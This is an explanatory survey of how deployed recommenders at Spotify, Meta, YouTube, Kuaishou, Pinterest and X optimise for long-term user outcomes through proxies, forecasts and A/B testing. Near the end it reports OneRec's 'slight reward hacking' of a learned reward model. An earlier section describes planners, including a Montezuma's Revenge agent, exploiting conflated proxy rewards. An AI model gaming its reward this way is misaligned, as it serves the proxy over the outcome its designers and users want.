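Surrogacy is close to the Markov property, which requires a user's state to contain everything from the past that helps predict the future. If the signals and background facts make up a complete state at the end of the test, it doesn't matter for predicting what happens later whether the old or the new ranker brought the user there. Surrogacy is a weaker condition because it only has to hold for one treatment and one late outcome, while the Markov property has to hold for every item and every next state.

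Engineers fit the index to people who continued under the old ranker, so it measures the old policy's value for the user's state at the end of the test. An experiment scored with the index therefore estimates the effect of using the new ranker during the test and then going back to the old one. Similarly, a Q-value is the value of showing one item and then going back to the old policy.

That suits a treatment that ends, such as a job-training course. But a new ranking formula stays in place after the test and keeps affecting users in ways that the early signals can't reflect. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* draws this distinction and notes that earlier work often used surrogates to estimate the long-term effects of short-term treatments.

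Suppose the fresh-and-weary app shows solid items to everyone, so all users are fresh and have a value of 60 minutes. The engineers then test bait for everyone over one period. Users listen for 10 minutes and end up weary, a state worth 57 minutes under the old policy, so the forecast is 10 + 0.9 × 57 = 61.3 minutes. Bait appears to gain 1.3 minutes, but if the company launches it for good, the value falls to 46, a loss of 14. The state is complete and the index is exact, but the forecast measures the value of one period of bait followed by a return to the old policy. A two-period test gives a forecast of 59.8 minutes, which is just below 60 and so correctly shows that bait for everyone is worse.

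The policy improvement theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because the tested policy also shows bait to weary users, for whom bait has the lower Q-value. The one-period test includes no weary users.

### From clicks to better proxies at Netflix and Pinterest

Netflix trains its recommender on proxy rewards, scores that engineers compute from what a member does after a recommendation. For example, finishing a series might score higher than a click. Pan and colleagues (Netflix, 2024) describe a cycle in which engineers form a hypothesis about what reflects long-term satisfaction, define a reward, train a bandit policy on it and run an A/B test.

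In A/B tests, a better model sometimes lowers members' long-term satisfaction even though it earns a higher proxy reward on past data, usually because the proxy doesn't fully match satisfaction. Netflix treats the model as a real improvement and adjusts the reward until the online results improve too. A weaker model may have done less harm with the same flawed proxy because it was worse at maximising it.

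Pinterest screens candidate proxies before building a ranker around them. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict later engagement from one day's behaviour, then checked which actions contributed most. Saves, deep exploration from one image to the next, and deep engagement with varied content were the best signs of retention. Heavy shallow browsing was often a misleading sign once the model accounted for how much each person had seen. People with sessions longer than five minutes also came back sooner, and their median time to return was about 2.2 hours shorter than that of people with shorter sessions. This evidence is observational, and keen users may simply do more of everything.

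*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) addresses how to credit a return visit to one recommendation. If a person comes back for a completely different purpose, the earlier session doesn't deserve the credit. The method therefore tracks whether people save an item and later revisit it, and gives a high rank to items likely to lead to both.

### Asking users whether they will come back

Meta's "Retentive Relevance" proxy comes from a survey in which users say, after a video, how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like it. Bakhshi and colleagues collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether these answers helped predict a return the next day. Adding the answer to a model that already used 28 days of behaviour raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. Questions about whether the video was worth the person's time, or matched their interests, gave no significant improvement.

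Few users see the survey, so a second model estimates the chance of a positive answer for each user and video. The ranker raises a video's score if that estimate is above 0.76 and lowers it if the estimate is below 0.38. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reported content fell by 1.36 per cent and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 per cent.

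Bakhshi and colleagues accept that next-day returns and a two-week test don't establish longer-run value. Several other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but that other models did not. The results depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform defined retention.

### A bonus at the end of the session

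Microsoft's Short Horizon Policy Improvement (SHPI) puts the forecast at the end of a session. Mazoure, Srinath and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reinforcement learner that plans within one session and ignores everything after it. They add a termination bonus, which approximates how the policy changes users' behaviour in later sessions:

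$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n + b(s_{\text{end}})$$

Suppose one sequence of recommendations brings 40 minutes of listening and leaves Ana in a state with a bonus of 80. Another brings 30 minutes and a bonus of 100. The second has the higher total, 130 to 120, so the learner selects it without simulating next week.

On four recommendation tasks, SHPI could outperform other reinforcement learners and bandits trained on immediate proxies when it had only limited interaction with users. The approach depends on the bonus, because only the bonus accounts for effects beyond the session.

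### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

YouTube goes further and learns the ranking formula itself. Its earlier formula combined predictions such as clicks and watch time using weights that engineers tuned by Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that uses the results of past trials to choose the next settings. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, replaced it with small neural networks that have roughly 10,000 parameters in total. These take the short-term predictions as inputs and estimate four quantities:

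- the chance that a user who reaches a video in the list clicks on it
- the chance that the user gives up on the list at that point
- the user's later satisfaction after a click
- the user's later satisfaction after giving up

The difference between the last two is the video's lift. It matters because a user who leaves one list may find something good through search or the home page. The system orders videos by

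$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times \text{lift}$$

Suppose video A has a click chance of 0.20, a leaving chance of 0.05 and a lift of 10, while video B has a click chance of 0.30, a leaving chance of 0.30 and a lift of 14. The formula puts A first, by 8 to 7, although B has the higher click chance times lift, by 4.2 to 2. This is because many people who might have clicked on the next video would leave at B. The pair's expected lift is 5.15 with A first and 5.0 with B first. Wu and colleagues prove that this ordering is optimal if users read from the top and only the video they click affects what follows.

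The networks learn from what users did over the past few days, so a label can cover at most a few days of later satisfaction. The data come from the policy that the networks will improve, and each experimental version learns from its own small share of traffic, such as 1 per cent. This is very close to policy iteration with a short label window.

In A/B tests lasting weeks, a simplified first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 per cent, and adding the chance of leaving raised it by a further 0.66 per cent. When the team removed the value of leaving from the formula, the page was credited with viewing that would otherwise have happened elsewhere. The satisfaction credited to it rose by 0.2 per cent, but the total across YouTube fell by 0.46 per cent.

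### The company as an outer loop

None of these systems decides for itself whether its proxy is a good one. Engineers do that by running A/B tests, keeping the changes that do well and starting again. The ranker is an inner loop that chooses items greedily, and the company is an outer loop that chooses the ranker's settings. If θ stands for the settings, such as the weight on a share, the outer loop picks

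$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{\theta \,\in\, \text{versions tested}} \ \text{measured retention under } \pi_\theta$$

*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes A/B tests at Netflix that focused on retention and medium-term engagement. Cunningham quotes YouTube engineers who wrote in 2016 that they constantly tuned their ranking objective using live tests.

The outer loop can give a ranker with a very short label the behaviour of a long-horizon planner. Take a ranker that predicts immediate minutes in the fresh-and-weary app. Bait beats a solid item by 4 minutes for fresh users and by 1 minute for weary ones, so the app shows bait to everyone. Now let the engineers add a fixed bonus to the score of every solid item:

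| Bonus for solid items | Resulting policy | Minutes a period in the long run |
|---|---|---:|
| 0 | Bait to everyone | 4 |
| 2 | Bait if fresh, solid if weary | 6.5 |
| 5 | Solid to everyone | 6 |

A long enough test of the three settings identifies the best policy, even though the model predicts nothing beyond the current period. Selecting settings this way may also reveal incentives that the greedy ranker would not show on its own.

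An A/B test changes all of a user's recommendations at once, so it can also reveal the benefit of a sequence that helps only when complete. In the habit app, where a builder raises the user's listening habit by one level, policy iteration needed three rounds to learn to show three builders in a row. A bonus of 2 for builders produces the whole sequence immediately, but the test has to run long enough to show the benefit. Starting from level 0, clips bring 3 minutes over three periods and builders bring none, but over four periods builders bring 20 minutes and clips bring 4.

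### How far a two-week test reaches

The length of the test limits how far ahead the outer loop optimises, unless the company adds a forecast. In a 14-day test, a recommendation on the first day has two weeks to affect the result and one on the last day has a few hours, so the average recommendation has about a week.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities know about such tests. Typical ones last from three days to three months. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the remaining gap keeps halving every 30 days, the tests detect the following shares of the long-run effect:

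| Length of test | Effect on the last day | Average effect over the test |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 days | 15% | 8% |
| 14 days | 28% | 15% |
| 30 days | 50% | 28% |
| 90 days | 88% | 58% |

If every change followed this curve, short tests would still rank the changes correctly, because all the effects would shrink in the same proportion. The serious cases are those where the effect changes sign, which specialists think are rare. Researchers at Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. At Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which examines the Netflix tests, concludes that running more, shorter tests is probably worth the loss of reliability.

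The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook turned off several quality terms in the ranking formula for a random group of users, including those that demoted clickbait and "ads farms". After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years they were less active overall. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had overtaken that of the comparison group. Two-week tests in the outer loop would probably have led to the wrong choice both times.

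It is hard to say how rare these reversals are. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies run long tests mostly on major changes, and stop a test early if the first results are very good or very bad. If a change does very badly for two weeks but would later recover, the company may stop the test before the recovery appears.

Google had studied slow effects of this kind a decade earlier. In work published in 2015, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang measured ads blindness, the tendency of people who have seen many poor advertisements to stop looking at them, and its opposite, "sightedness", on Google Search. Sigerson and colleagues report that in this study the effect of showing more or fewer advertisements followed a simple exponential curve, steep at first and then levelling off. On mobile phones it was still growing after many weeks. Analysts can fit a regular curve like this to the first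 few weeks and extrapolate, but they need some long experiments to establish its shape.

### Few settings, tested slowly

The outer loop of A/B testing has a better objective than most rankers but learns from far less information. A ranker gets a label from every recommendation, while an A/B test produces one comparison between two versions.

Suppose people open an app on 7 days out of 14 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 days. A change that raises this average by 0.1 per cent adds 0.007 of a day. Each group needs about 4 million users for that difference to be twice its standard error. An app with 100 million users can therefore compare about 24 versions at once, or roughly 600 a year with two-week tests. A formula with ten weights, each with three possible settings, has 59,049 possible versions. Companies can put the same person in several tests at once, and the largest run more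 than 10,000 experiments a year, but those experiments cover every part of the product.

One reason Wu and colleagues give for learning YouTube's formula instead of tuning it is that each extra weight makes the search harder. Their system uses both approaches. The networks fit thousands of parameters to a few days of behaviour, and engineers use live tests to set the handful of weights that define the reward.

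A company can also try to learn from past experiments which early signals correlate with later retention. A plain comparison across experiments is misleading when the true effects are small. If one test group happens to contain more enthusiasts, both its clicks and its retention will be high, even if the treatment did nothing. One remedy is to randomly split each experiment's users in half and compare clicks in one half with retention in the other, so that the chance differences affecting clicks are unrelated to those affecting retention.

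Even a proxy learned from experiments can stop working once teams optimise for it. One specialist gave the example of day-7 engagement, which had correlated with day-60 engagement in past tests. A team could raise day-7 engagement by sending a notification every seven days, without creating the habit that had made it a useful predictor. Such a change breaks what Athey and colleagues call comparability.

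### Year-long holdouts

The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends in *Better Feeds* that platforms run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months. A randomly chosen group would keep the recommender's initial design, while everyone else received the year's changes. A new holdout group would start each year. The holdout group would receive only changes meant to reduce immediate harm, such as exposure to material about eating disorders, without increasing engagement or revenue.

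Platforms would publish aggregate results on retention, users' assessments of their experience, and measures of harm or benefit. An independent auditor would check these results, partly because a company could make its new design look good by neglecting the old one, for instance by not retraining the old design's models. The report also asks platforms to disclose how they measure long-term value and which metrics they use to judge product teams.

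A year is long enough to detect harms that a 60-day label and a two-week test both miss. The invented item from earlier adds 1 minute of listening today and takes away 2 minutes in total between days 61 and 160. A two-week test would show a gain of 1 minute a day. By the second half of the year, the holdout group would be listening for 1 minute a day more than everyone else.

A year-long holdout, however, measures the combined effect of perhaps hundreds of changes. It can show that something went wrong but not which change to reverse, and Sigerson and colleagues list separating such effects as an unsolved problem. The institute mainly hopes that public results would change what companies reward their teams for. If that worked, companies would still run the faster tests, but the holdout would improve their targets.

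### When a forecast becomes a reward

Many proxies already contain a forecast. A save matters mostly because of the visits it may lead to, and Spotify's estimate of how often people return to a show is a forecast by design. If engineers use such a proxy as the reward for a learner that also plans ahead, the learner can count the same future visits more than once, because it adds up rewards that each already include later visits.

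Suppose the reward in each period is an accurate forecast V of all discounted listening from then on, under the policy that the learner actually follows. The learner's total is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{j}\, V(s_j) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (i+1)\,\gamma^{i}\, r_i$$

A minute of listening i periods from now is part of today's forecast and of each of the next i forecasts, so it counts i + 1 times. With a γ of 0.983, a minute 30 days from now should have a weight of 0.6 but gets 18.5.

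The outcome can be worse if the forecast assumes steps that the learner never takes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this in an example with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The common state has a reward of 0, and an attempt to move out of it succeeds only with a small probability ε in each period. A successful move leads to an instrumental state with a reward of −1, which is worth entering only because moving again leads to the terminal goal, with a large reward M. From there, the system always returns to the common state.

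With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, no policy does better than moving whenever possible. A round trip then takes 102 periods on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a period. The worst policy moves into the instrumental state and stays there, earning −1 a period.

Now suppose the designers give some credit for being close to the goal. If the common state's value is 0, the instrumental state's value under the best policy is 18.6 and the terminal goal's is 19.8. Marklund and colleagues define a proxy that conflates reward and value to a degree β:

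$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V^*$$

With β at 10 per cent, the proxy reward in the instrumental state is −0.9 + 1.86 = 0.96, which a planner can collect every period by staying there. If it moves on, it collects about 20 once but then waits in the common state, for an average of only 0.21 a period. So it stays, and its true reward is −1 a period, the worst possible. In this example, conflation above about 6 per cent is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the same thing happens once M is large enough and ε small enough.

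A greedy learner that picks the action with the best expected proxy in the next period behaves quite differently:

| Degree of conflation | Planner's true reward per period | Greedy learner's true reward per period |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.19 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | 0.19 |
| 100% | −1 | 0.19 |

With no conflation, the greedy learner never leaves the common state, because the next state has a reward of −1. At 10 per cent conflation, it moves to the instrumental state, because 0.96 is better than 0. It then moves to the terminal goal, because that goal's proxy of about 20 is better than another 0.96. So the greedy learner reaches the goal only with the forecast that makes the planner fail. It compares forecasts without adding them up, so it can't profit from collecting the same one repeatedly.

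A greedy ranker with a 60-day label avoids this error for the same reason. If engineers gave those 60-day totals as daily rewards to a reinforcement learner with a long horizon, the learner would count one day's listening up to 60 times. A greedy ranker can still choose badly if its forecast is wrong, as when it predicts purchases from clickbait.

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is prone to the planner's error when a state with a high reward is hard to revisit and a state with a high value but a low reward is easy to revisit. A subscription app could have both properties, since a member renews once a year but can add shows to a watchlist every day. Their practical example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

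Human judgements are a likely source of confusion between reward and value, because people consider the future when they choose. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by what those steps will lead to, a standard method of learning rewards from choices recovers the value function and treats it as the reward. Meta explicitly asks for a forecast in its survey, so the answers could be mistaken for rewards in the same way, but this is not a problem for a greedy ranker. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes how to avoid the confusion by modelling each choice as depending on the rewards within a sequence plus the value of its final state, and learning rewards and values separately.

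A designer who wants both a planner and a forecast can also count the forecast only once. SHPI does this by adding its bonus at the end of the session, in place of the later rewards that the learner ignores. Another method rewards only the change in the forecast from one period to the next. In the three-state example, entering the instrumental state then earns a bonus of 18.6, and staying there earns nothing more. Returning to the common state subtracts all the bonuses earned since leaving it, so the best policy stays the same.

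The outer loop can bring the error back even when the ranker is greedy. Suppose engineers compare two versions by the total proxy reward each collects during a test, with 10 per cent conflation. A version that keeps users in the instrumental state scores 0.96 a period, and a version that moves them on scores 0.21. The test adds up forecasts as a planner would, so the engineers keep the worse version. To avoid this, they have to measure the late outcome in a test long enough for it to occur. In this example, one round trip takes 102 periods.

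## How far deployed recommenders fit the description

Between 2019 and 2024, engineers at YouTube, Meta, Kuaishou and Spotify published accounts of live recommenders that optimised for delayed outcomes. The accounts describe the systems as tested, and the companies may have changed or replaced them since. The useful points of comparison are what each model predicted, how far ahead it counted rewards, how many times the company improved the policy, whose behaviour supplied the data, and what happened in the live tests.

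### A 60-day forecast at Spotify

Spotify's podcast system comes closest to a greedy ranker with a label measured over a long period. It estimates how many extra days a user will listen to a show if the app recommends it now. Maystre and colleagues chose a fixed 60-day window rather than a discount factor with the same average horizon.

They split the Q-value into the user's response today and the change in habit that follows. Leaving out a term that is the same for every show, the value of a recommendation is

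$$\left(p_{\text{shown}} - p_{\text{not shown}}\right) \times \left(1 + V_{\text{listen}} - V_{\text{no listen}}\right)$$

The first bracket is how much the recommendation raises the chance of listening today. The second is 1, for today's listening, plus the extra later days of listening that it leads to.

Suppose Ana plays a news podcast almost every morning. A banner raises her chance of playing it today from 78 to 80 per cent. She will play it on 45 later days if she listens today and on 44.5 if she doesn't, so listening today adds 1.5 days, including today. The banner therefore adds an average of 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 days. Ana has also drifted away from a history series. A banner would raise her chance of playing it today from 2 to 10 per cent, and playing it today would raise the number of later days from 4 to 12. That banner adds an average of 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 days, so the app should show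 the history series, although with a banner Ana is eight times as likely to play the news.

These forecasts need a record of each user's history with each show. Spotify keeps several moving averages, which it updates every day:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \alpha\, z_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\times(1 \text{ if the user listened, otherwise } 0)$$

An average with a low α reflects the last few days, while one with an α near 1 changes over months. Together they distinguish someone who has just started a show from someone who used to play it often.

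The live tests covered only shows that were new to the user. For these, the formula reduces to the chance that the user tries the show multiplied by one plus the expected number of later listening days. An existing model estimated the chance. To predict the later days, the engineers fitted a list of numbers to each show and combined it with an existing list that describes the user's tastes. A show with a 10 per cent chance of a first listen and 2 expected later days scores 0.30, while one with a 6 per cent chance and 8 expected later days scores 0.54. A ranker that maximises first listens would choose the first show despite its lower score.

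In the first test, which ran for a week in 12 markets, each user got one banner recommendation from a pool of 3 to 74 shows chosen by editors. Spotify then followed the users for 60 days. For 37 per cent of them, all the policies in the test picked the same show. Among the rest, the long-term policy raised listening to the recommended show by 81 per cent compared with a policy that maximised first listens. The number of days on which people played the show rose by 32 per cent, although fewer people tried it. Median listening also rose by more than 80 per cent, so the increase did not come only from a few enthusiasts.

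The 81 per cent figure counts only the recommended show, so some of that listening may have replaced other podcasts. A nine-week test gives a better idea of the overall gain. It reordered a whole shelf of recommendations, drawn from tens of thousands of shows. The gain built up over many weeks. By the eighth week, users with the long-term policy spent 1.7 per cent more minutes listening to podcasts across the app, and 5.4 per cent more of them had found a show they kept playing.

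The two tests match different parts of the theory. The banner test changed one recommendation and left the rest to the incumbent policy, which is the situation a Q-value describes. The shelf test kept the new policy in place for nine weeks, so it is closer to the permanent switch that the policy improvement theorem covers.

Maystre and colleagues also estimate that their method needs up to 120,000 times less data than a generic one. They used both methods in the banner test to measure the difference between the long-term policy and the old one. The generic method, which averages users' total podcast listening over 60 days, couldn't distinguish the two policies even with 2.56 million recommendations. Its standard error was more than 350 times that of their method. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the generic method would need about 350² times as much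 data to be as precise.

The comparison measures noise and leaves out bias. Part of the saving in data comes from assuming that recommending one show doesn't affect listening to others. The generic method would include such effects, but it is impractical because it needs 120,000 times as much data.

Maystre and colleagues report only one round of policy iteration, describing themselves as "satisfied with a single policy update". Spotify went on to use the method in several parts of the app. A central team maintains the long-term forecasts, and other teams combine them with their own short-term models. If Spotify has refitted those forecasts using data from people who found shows under the new policy, it has begun a second round.

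### A small correction to Meta's auction

At Meta, Xu and colleagues blended each advertisement's auction score with a Q-value that counts conversions, such as purchases or subscriptions. The system stored 15 days of history, but its discount factor of about 0.8 a day put 79 per cent of the weight on the first week and made the average horizon five days, so its effective reach was shorter than 15 days. The team was working on storing up to 60 days of history, which would extend that reach little without a higher discount factor.

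The Q-value had a weight of 0.96 in the blended score but contributed less than 8 per cent of the total, so it made only a small correction to the auction. The old score is much larger than the Q-value because it includes the advertiser's bid. At that weight, the old score has to be at least 276 times as large as the Q-value to keep the Q-value's share below 8 per cent.

Retraining every 12 hours still amounts to one policy improvement if, as Xu and colleagues state, the data came from the old auction policy. But they don't say whether they excluded the test group's data. If they included it, the effect would usually have been small, because the group made up only 2 per cent of users, but larger for advertisements that the new policy strongly favoured. If the new policy showed an advertisement ten times as often as the old policy did to similar users, the test group would have supplied about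 17 per cent of the data on that advertisement, and the Q-value would have partly reflected the new policy. Overall, the test was very close to a single improvement. After a full launch, each retraining would be a further step, which the proof for the blended score doesn't cover.

The six-week test had 40 million users in each group. Conversions rose by 4 to 10 per cent, while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. This is a large effect, but some of it may be unrelated to long-term behaviour, because the Q-value includes the conversion that immediately follows an advertisement and, unlike the old score, doesn't multiply it by the bid.

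For example, suppose one advertiser bids $30 for a conversion with a 1 per cent probability, and another bids $14.80 for one with a 2 per cent probability. The old scores are 0.300 and 0.296, so the first wins. Adding only the probability of an immediate conversion changes the scores to 0.310 and 0.316, so the second wins and immediate conversions double. A third test group whose ranker added only this probability would have shown how much of the gain came from later behaviour. Xu and colleagues also give no revenue figures, so the cost of the extra conversions is unknown.

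### Counting across visits at YouTube and Kuaishou

Maystre and colleagues describe YouTube's SlateQ as optimising engagement within a single viewing session, and its theory does focus on sessions. The live version looked further ahead. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, it learned from pairs of consecutive visits to YouTube's homepage, which could be days apart, and counted engagement up to a maximum number of days that the researchers don't disclose. The weight on a later visit depended on the time that had passed:

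$$\text{weight} = \gamma^{(t_2 - t_1)/c}$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the times of the two visits, and c sets how quickly the weight falls. If γ were 0.9 and c were one day, a visit two days later would have a weight of 0.81, no matter how often the user came back in between.

The researchers replaced the ranking formula's prediction of immediate engagement with a prediction of long-term engagement. They kept the other predictions, the network design and its inputs the same, so any difference in results should come from the new label. The test lasted three weeks and covered a small share of users, who spent significantly more time watching than the control group throughout. The researchers describe the change as a one-step policy improvement. The test was too short to show whether the gain would last for months.

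Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, went further and used return visits as a reward. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a system that tries to shorten the time before people open the app again. Let $T_i$ be the gap between session i and the next one. The system minimises

$$T_1 + \gamma T_2 + \gamma^2 T_3 + \dots$$

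The discount factor is 0.95 per session, with no discounting within a session, so the average horizon is 20 sessions. That is about a week for someone who opens the app three times a day and 40 days for someone who opens it every other day, so the system optimises over fewer days for more frequent users.

Each time the app requests more videos, the reinforcement learner sets eight weights, each between 0 and 4, for existing predictions of watch time, likes, follows and other responses. The app adds up the weighted predictions for each video and shows the six videos with the highest scores, so the learner doesn't pick videos directly. Engineers usually tune such weights for everyone at once with A/B tests, but this system sets them for each user at each request.

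Return times depend on many things that recommendations don't control, such as weekends and news events. To reduce this noise, the system divides the actual time until a user returns by the time it forecast. If it forecasts 8 hours and the user stays away for 12, it records 1.5, and it caps values at 3. It uses separate policies for highly active and less active users so that the first group doesn't dominate the training. A return may also come hours or days after the recommendations that led to it, which leaves the learner with little feedback in the meantime. The system therefore also rewards immediate watch time and interactions, and adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The combined estimate of these rewards has the same weight as the estimate of return times, so the system optimises engagement as well as retention.

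Cai and colleagues also built a simulator from public Kuaishou data, which gives some idea of how much the long horizon matters. Simulated users came back after 2.001 days on average when a simple version of the method counted only the next return, and after 1.961 days when it also counted later returns, with a discount factor of 0.9. The full method, which adds other techniques such as dividing by the forecast, cut the average to 1.892 days, a larger reduction than the longer horizon gave.

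In the live test, the control group had more familiar, fixed methods, with ranking weights tuned by an automated search. After about 100 days, people with the new system opened the app 0.45 per cent more often than the control group. Daily active users were up by 0.2 per cent and next-day retention by 0.053 per cent, both of which Kuaishou considers significant. Kuaishou then launched the system fully.

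This system made many small policy improvements because it kept training during the test. One network estimated future return times under the current policy, and another adjusted the ranking weights to shorten them. The lead over the control group grew for about 100 days, as expected if each improvement built on the last. But the number of daily active users responds slowly to changes in ranking, so a single fixed change can produce a similar curve. It is therefore unclear from the live results whether the growth came from better policies or slowly changing habits. Cai and colleagues also don't explain why the lead jumped between days 80 and 100.

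### Reinforcement learning that ends with one video

Since 2025, companies have used reinforcement learning in generative recommenders, a new type of recommender that works much like a language model. A single model generates a code for the next item, replacing the usual chain of retrieval and ranking models. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a prominent example, Kuaishou's OneRec.

Every video has a code of three tokens, which run from broad to fine distinctions. The model first learns to predict the codes of videos from past logs. For the reinforcement learning stage, it generates 512 candidate videos for each of a random sample of users. A separate reward model gives every candidate a score r, and the system compares that score with the rest of the group:

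$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training then makes videos with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

The reward model is trained on clicks, views, likes and other responses to individual videos. It scores each recommendation separately, with no term for the user's next state or later visits, so this is a contextual bandit with a predicted reward. The recommender learns to produce the three tokens that identify one video, and the episode ends after the third token. Kuaishou calls the training "on-policy" because the current model generates the candidates, but users don't have to see them, since the reward model predicts their responses.

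*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the same structure, with rewards that come from a "teacher" model that stays fixed during training. It introduces a more stable training rule, which limits how strongly any one poorly rated item can change the model, and tests it on public datasets. Extra training of this kind fits the recommender more closely to the teacher's scores, but it doesn't add planning depth, because no round measures what users do under the new policy. A greedy ranker with a 60-day label optimises much further ahead than these reinforcement learners.

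Another part of OneRec's training may optimise slightly further ahead. Alongside the reinforcement learning, the model keeps learning to imitate real sessions, excluding the half with the shortest play time. This favours videos that appear in long sessions, including those that keep people watching afterwards. But it credits every video in a long session equally, whether or not it helped prolong the session.

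*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes a version of OneRec that generates a whole list of videos for a session. It was trained on pairs of lists, one of which the reward model had scored higher than the other, and it raised total watch time by 1.68 per cent. Such a model can choose videos that go well together, but still only within one session.

The main live test of OneRec ran for a week on 5 per cent of traffic on Kuaishou's two apps. On its own, the generative model only matched the existing recommender, with changes in time spent of 0.01 and 0.06 per cent. When engineers added a greedy step, using the reward model to select from the generated videos by predicted immediate response, time spent rose by 0.54 and 1.24 per cent. A seven-day measure of how long users stay active also rose, by 0.05 and 0.08 per cent. Kuaishou then gave OneRec about a quarter of its traffic.

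A recommender can also exploit errors in a learned reward. In one experiment, the only reward was the predicted chance that the user would view the video. Generating candidates with the current model, instead of an older fixed one, raised this prediction by 5.6 per cent, but the gain in time spent over Kuaishou's traditional system rose only from 1.51 to 1.56 per cent. The engineers attributed this to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model had found videos that the reward model overrated. With both versions, people also watched over 13 per cent fewer videos than with that system. When the reward combined several user responses, reinforcement learning increased both time spent and the number of videos watched.

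Engineers also had to correct OneRec's reward when the system began to show more videos from content farms, which mostly repackage other people's clips. They reduced the reward for these videos whenever their share went above a target, which cut their exposure by 9.59 per cent without reducing watch time. The company made this change because it judged that the videos might harm the platform. The reward model gave no basis for penalising them, since people did watch them.

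The next version, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), relies more on real users. Its rewards come from actual viewing, adjusted for video length so that long videos don't score higher just for being long. Results improved when the training data included OneRec's own recommendations. This is much closer to the retraining loop, because the results of one policy help to shape the next. But if the reward covers only the response to one video, further rounds of retraining won't make the policy optimise further ahead.

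*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a recommender with separate components for watch time, sharing and new videos. Ordinary training reduced watch time to a yes-or-no label, but the reinforcement learning uses the actual amount of time people watched. This raised the model's recall for watch time from 0.1999 to 0.2031. The reward is more precise, but watch time is still an immediate response.

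### The predictions in X's published code

X's "For You" feed also ranks posts by short-term predictions. X announced the release of its current ranking code on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports. According to Mintlify's *Scoring and Ranking*, a guide to the code, the feed scores each post by a weighted sum of predicted responses, then lowers the scores of posts from authors who already appear in the feed and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow.

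None of these steps predicts whether the user will come back next week. An update in May 2026 gave X's ranker a fuller record of each user's state, including the topics they follow and the posts they have already been shown, but the outcomes it predicts are as short-term as before.

The code alone doesn't show how far ahead X as a whole optimises, because that also depends on how the company tests and chooses the weights.

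Some large, recently documented systems, including OneRec and X, therefore still use short labels. But YouTube's Learned Ranking Function, published in 2024, counts satisfaction over the following few days, and Pinterest's 2026 ranker counts valuable actions later in the session.

### The systems compared

The table gives the best estimate for each system as of its published account. "Improvement steps" counts policy improvements that used real users' responses.

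| System | Label or reward | Reach | Improvement steps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube SlateQ, 2019 | Engagement now and on later visits | Up to an undisclosed number of days | One | Three-week test; significantly more engagement |
| Meta auction, 2023 | Conversions | Five days on average | One, or slightly more | Six-week test; 4–10% more conversions |
| Kuaishou retention learner, 2023 | Time until the next visit, plus immediate engagement | About 20 sessions | Many small ones | Test of over 100 days; 0.2% more daily active users |
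| Spotify podcasts, 2024 | Days of listening to the recommended show | 60 days | One | Nine-week test; 1.7% more podcast listening |
| YouTube Learned Ranking Function, 2024 | Satisfaction after a click or after leaving the list | A few days | Probably many | Tests lasting weeks; gains of 0.21% and a further 0.66% in satisfaction |
| Kuaishou OneRec, 2025 | Predicted clicks, views and likes | One video, or a session for the imitation part | Unclear; the reward model supplies most of the feedback | One-week test; 0.54% and 1.24% more time spent |
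| X "For You", 2026 | Probabilities of likes, replies and other responses | One post | Retraining adds no planning depth | Published code |

None of these systems combines a label of a month or more with a documented series of retraining rounds. Spotify's system uses a label that long, but Spotify reports only one improvement. Kuaishou's retention learner made many improvements, but it adjusted ranking weights gradually instead of making a full greedy choice in each round. The prediction that repeated greedy choice on 60-day totals approaches the best long-horizon policy therefore rests on mathematics and simulations. The live tests mainly support the more modest claim that one improvement using a longer label can beat a well-tuned short-term ranker.

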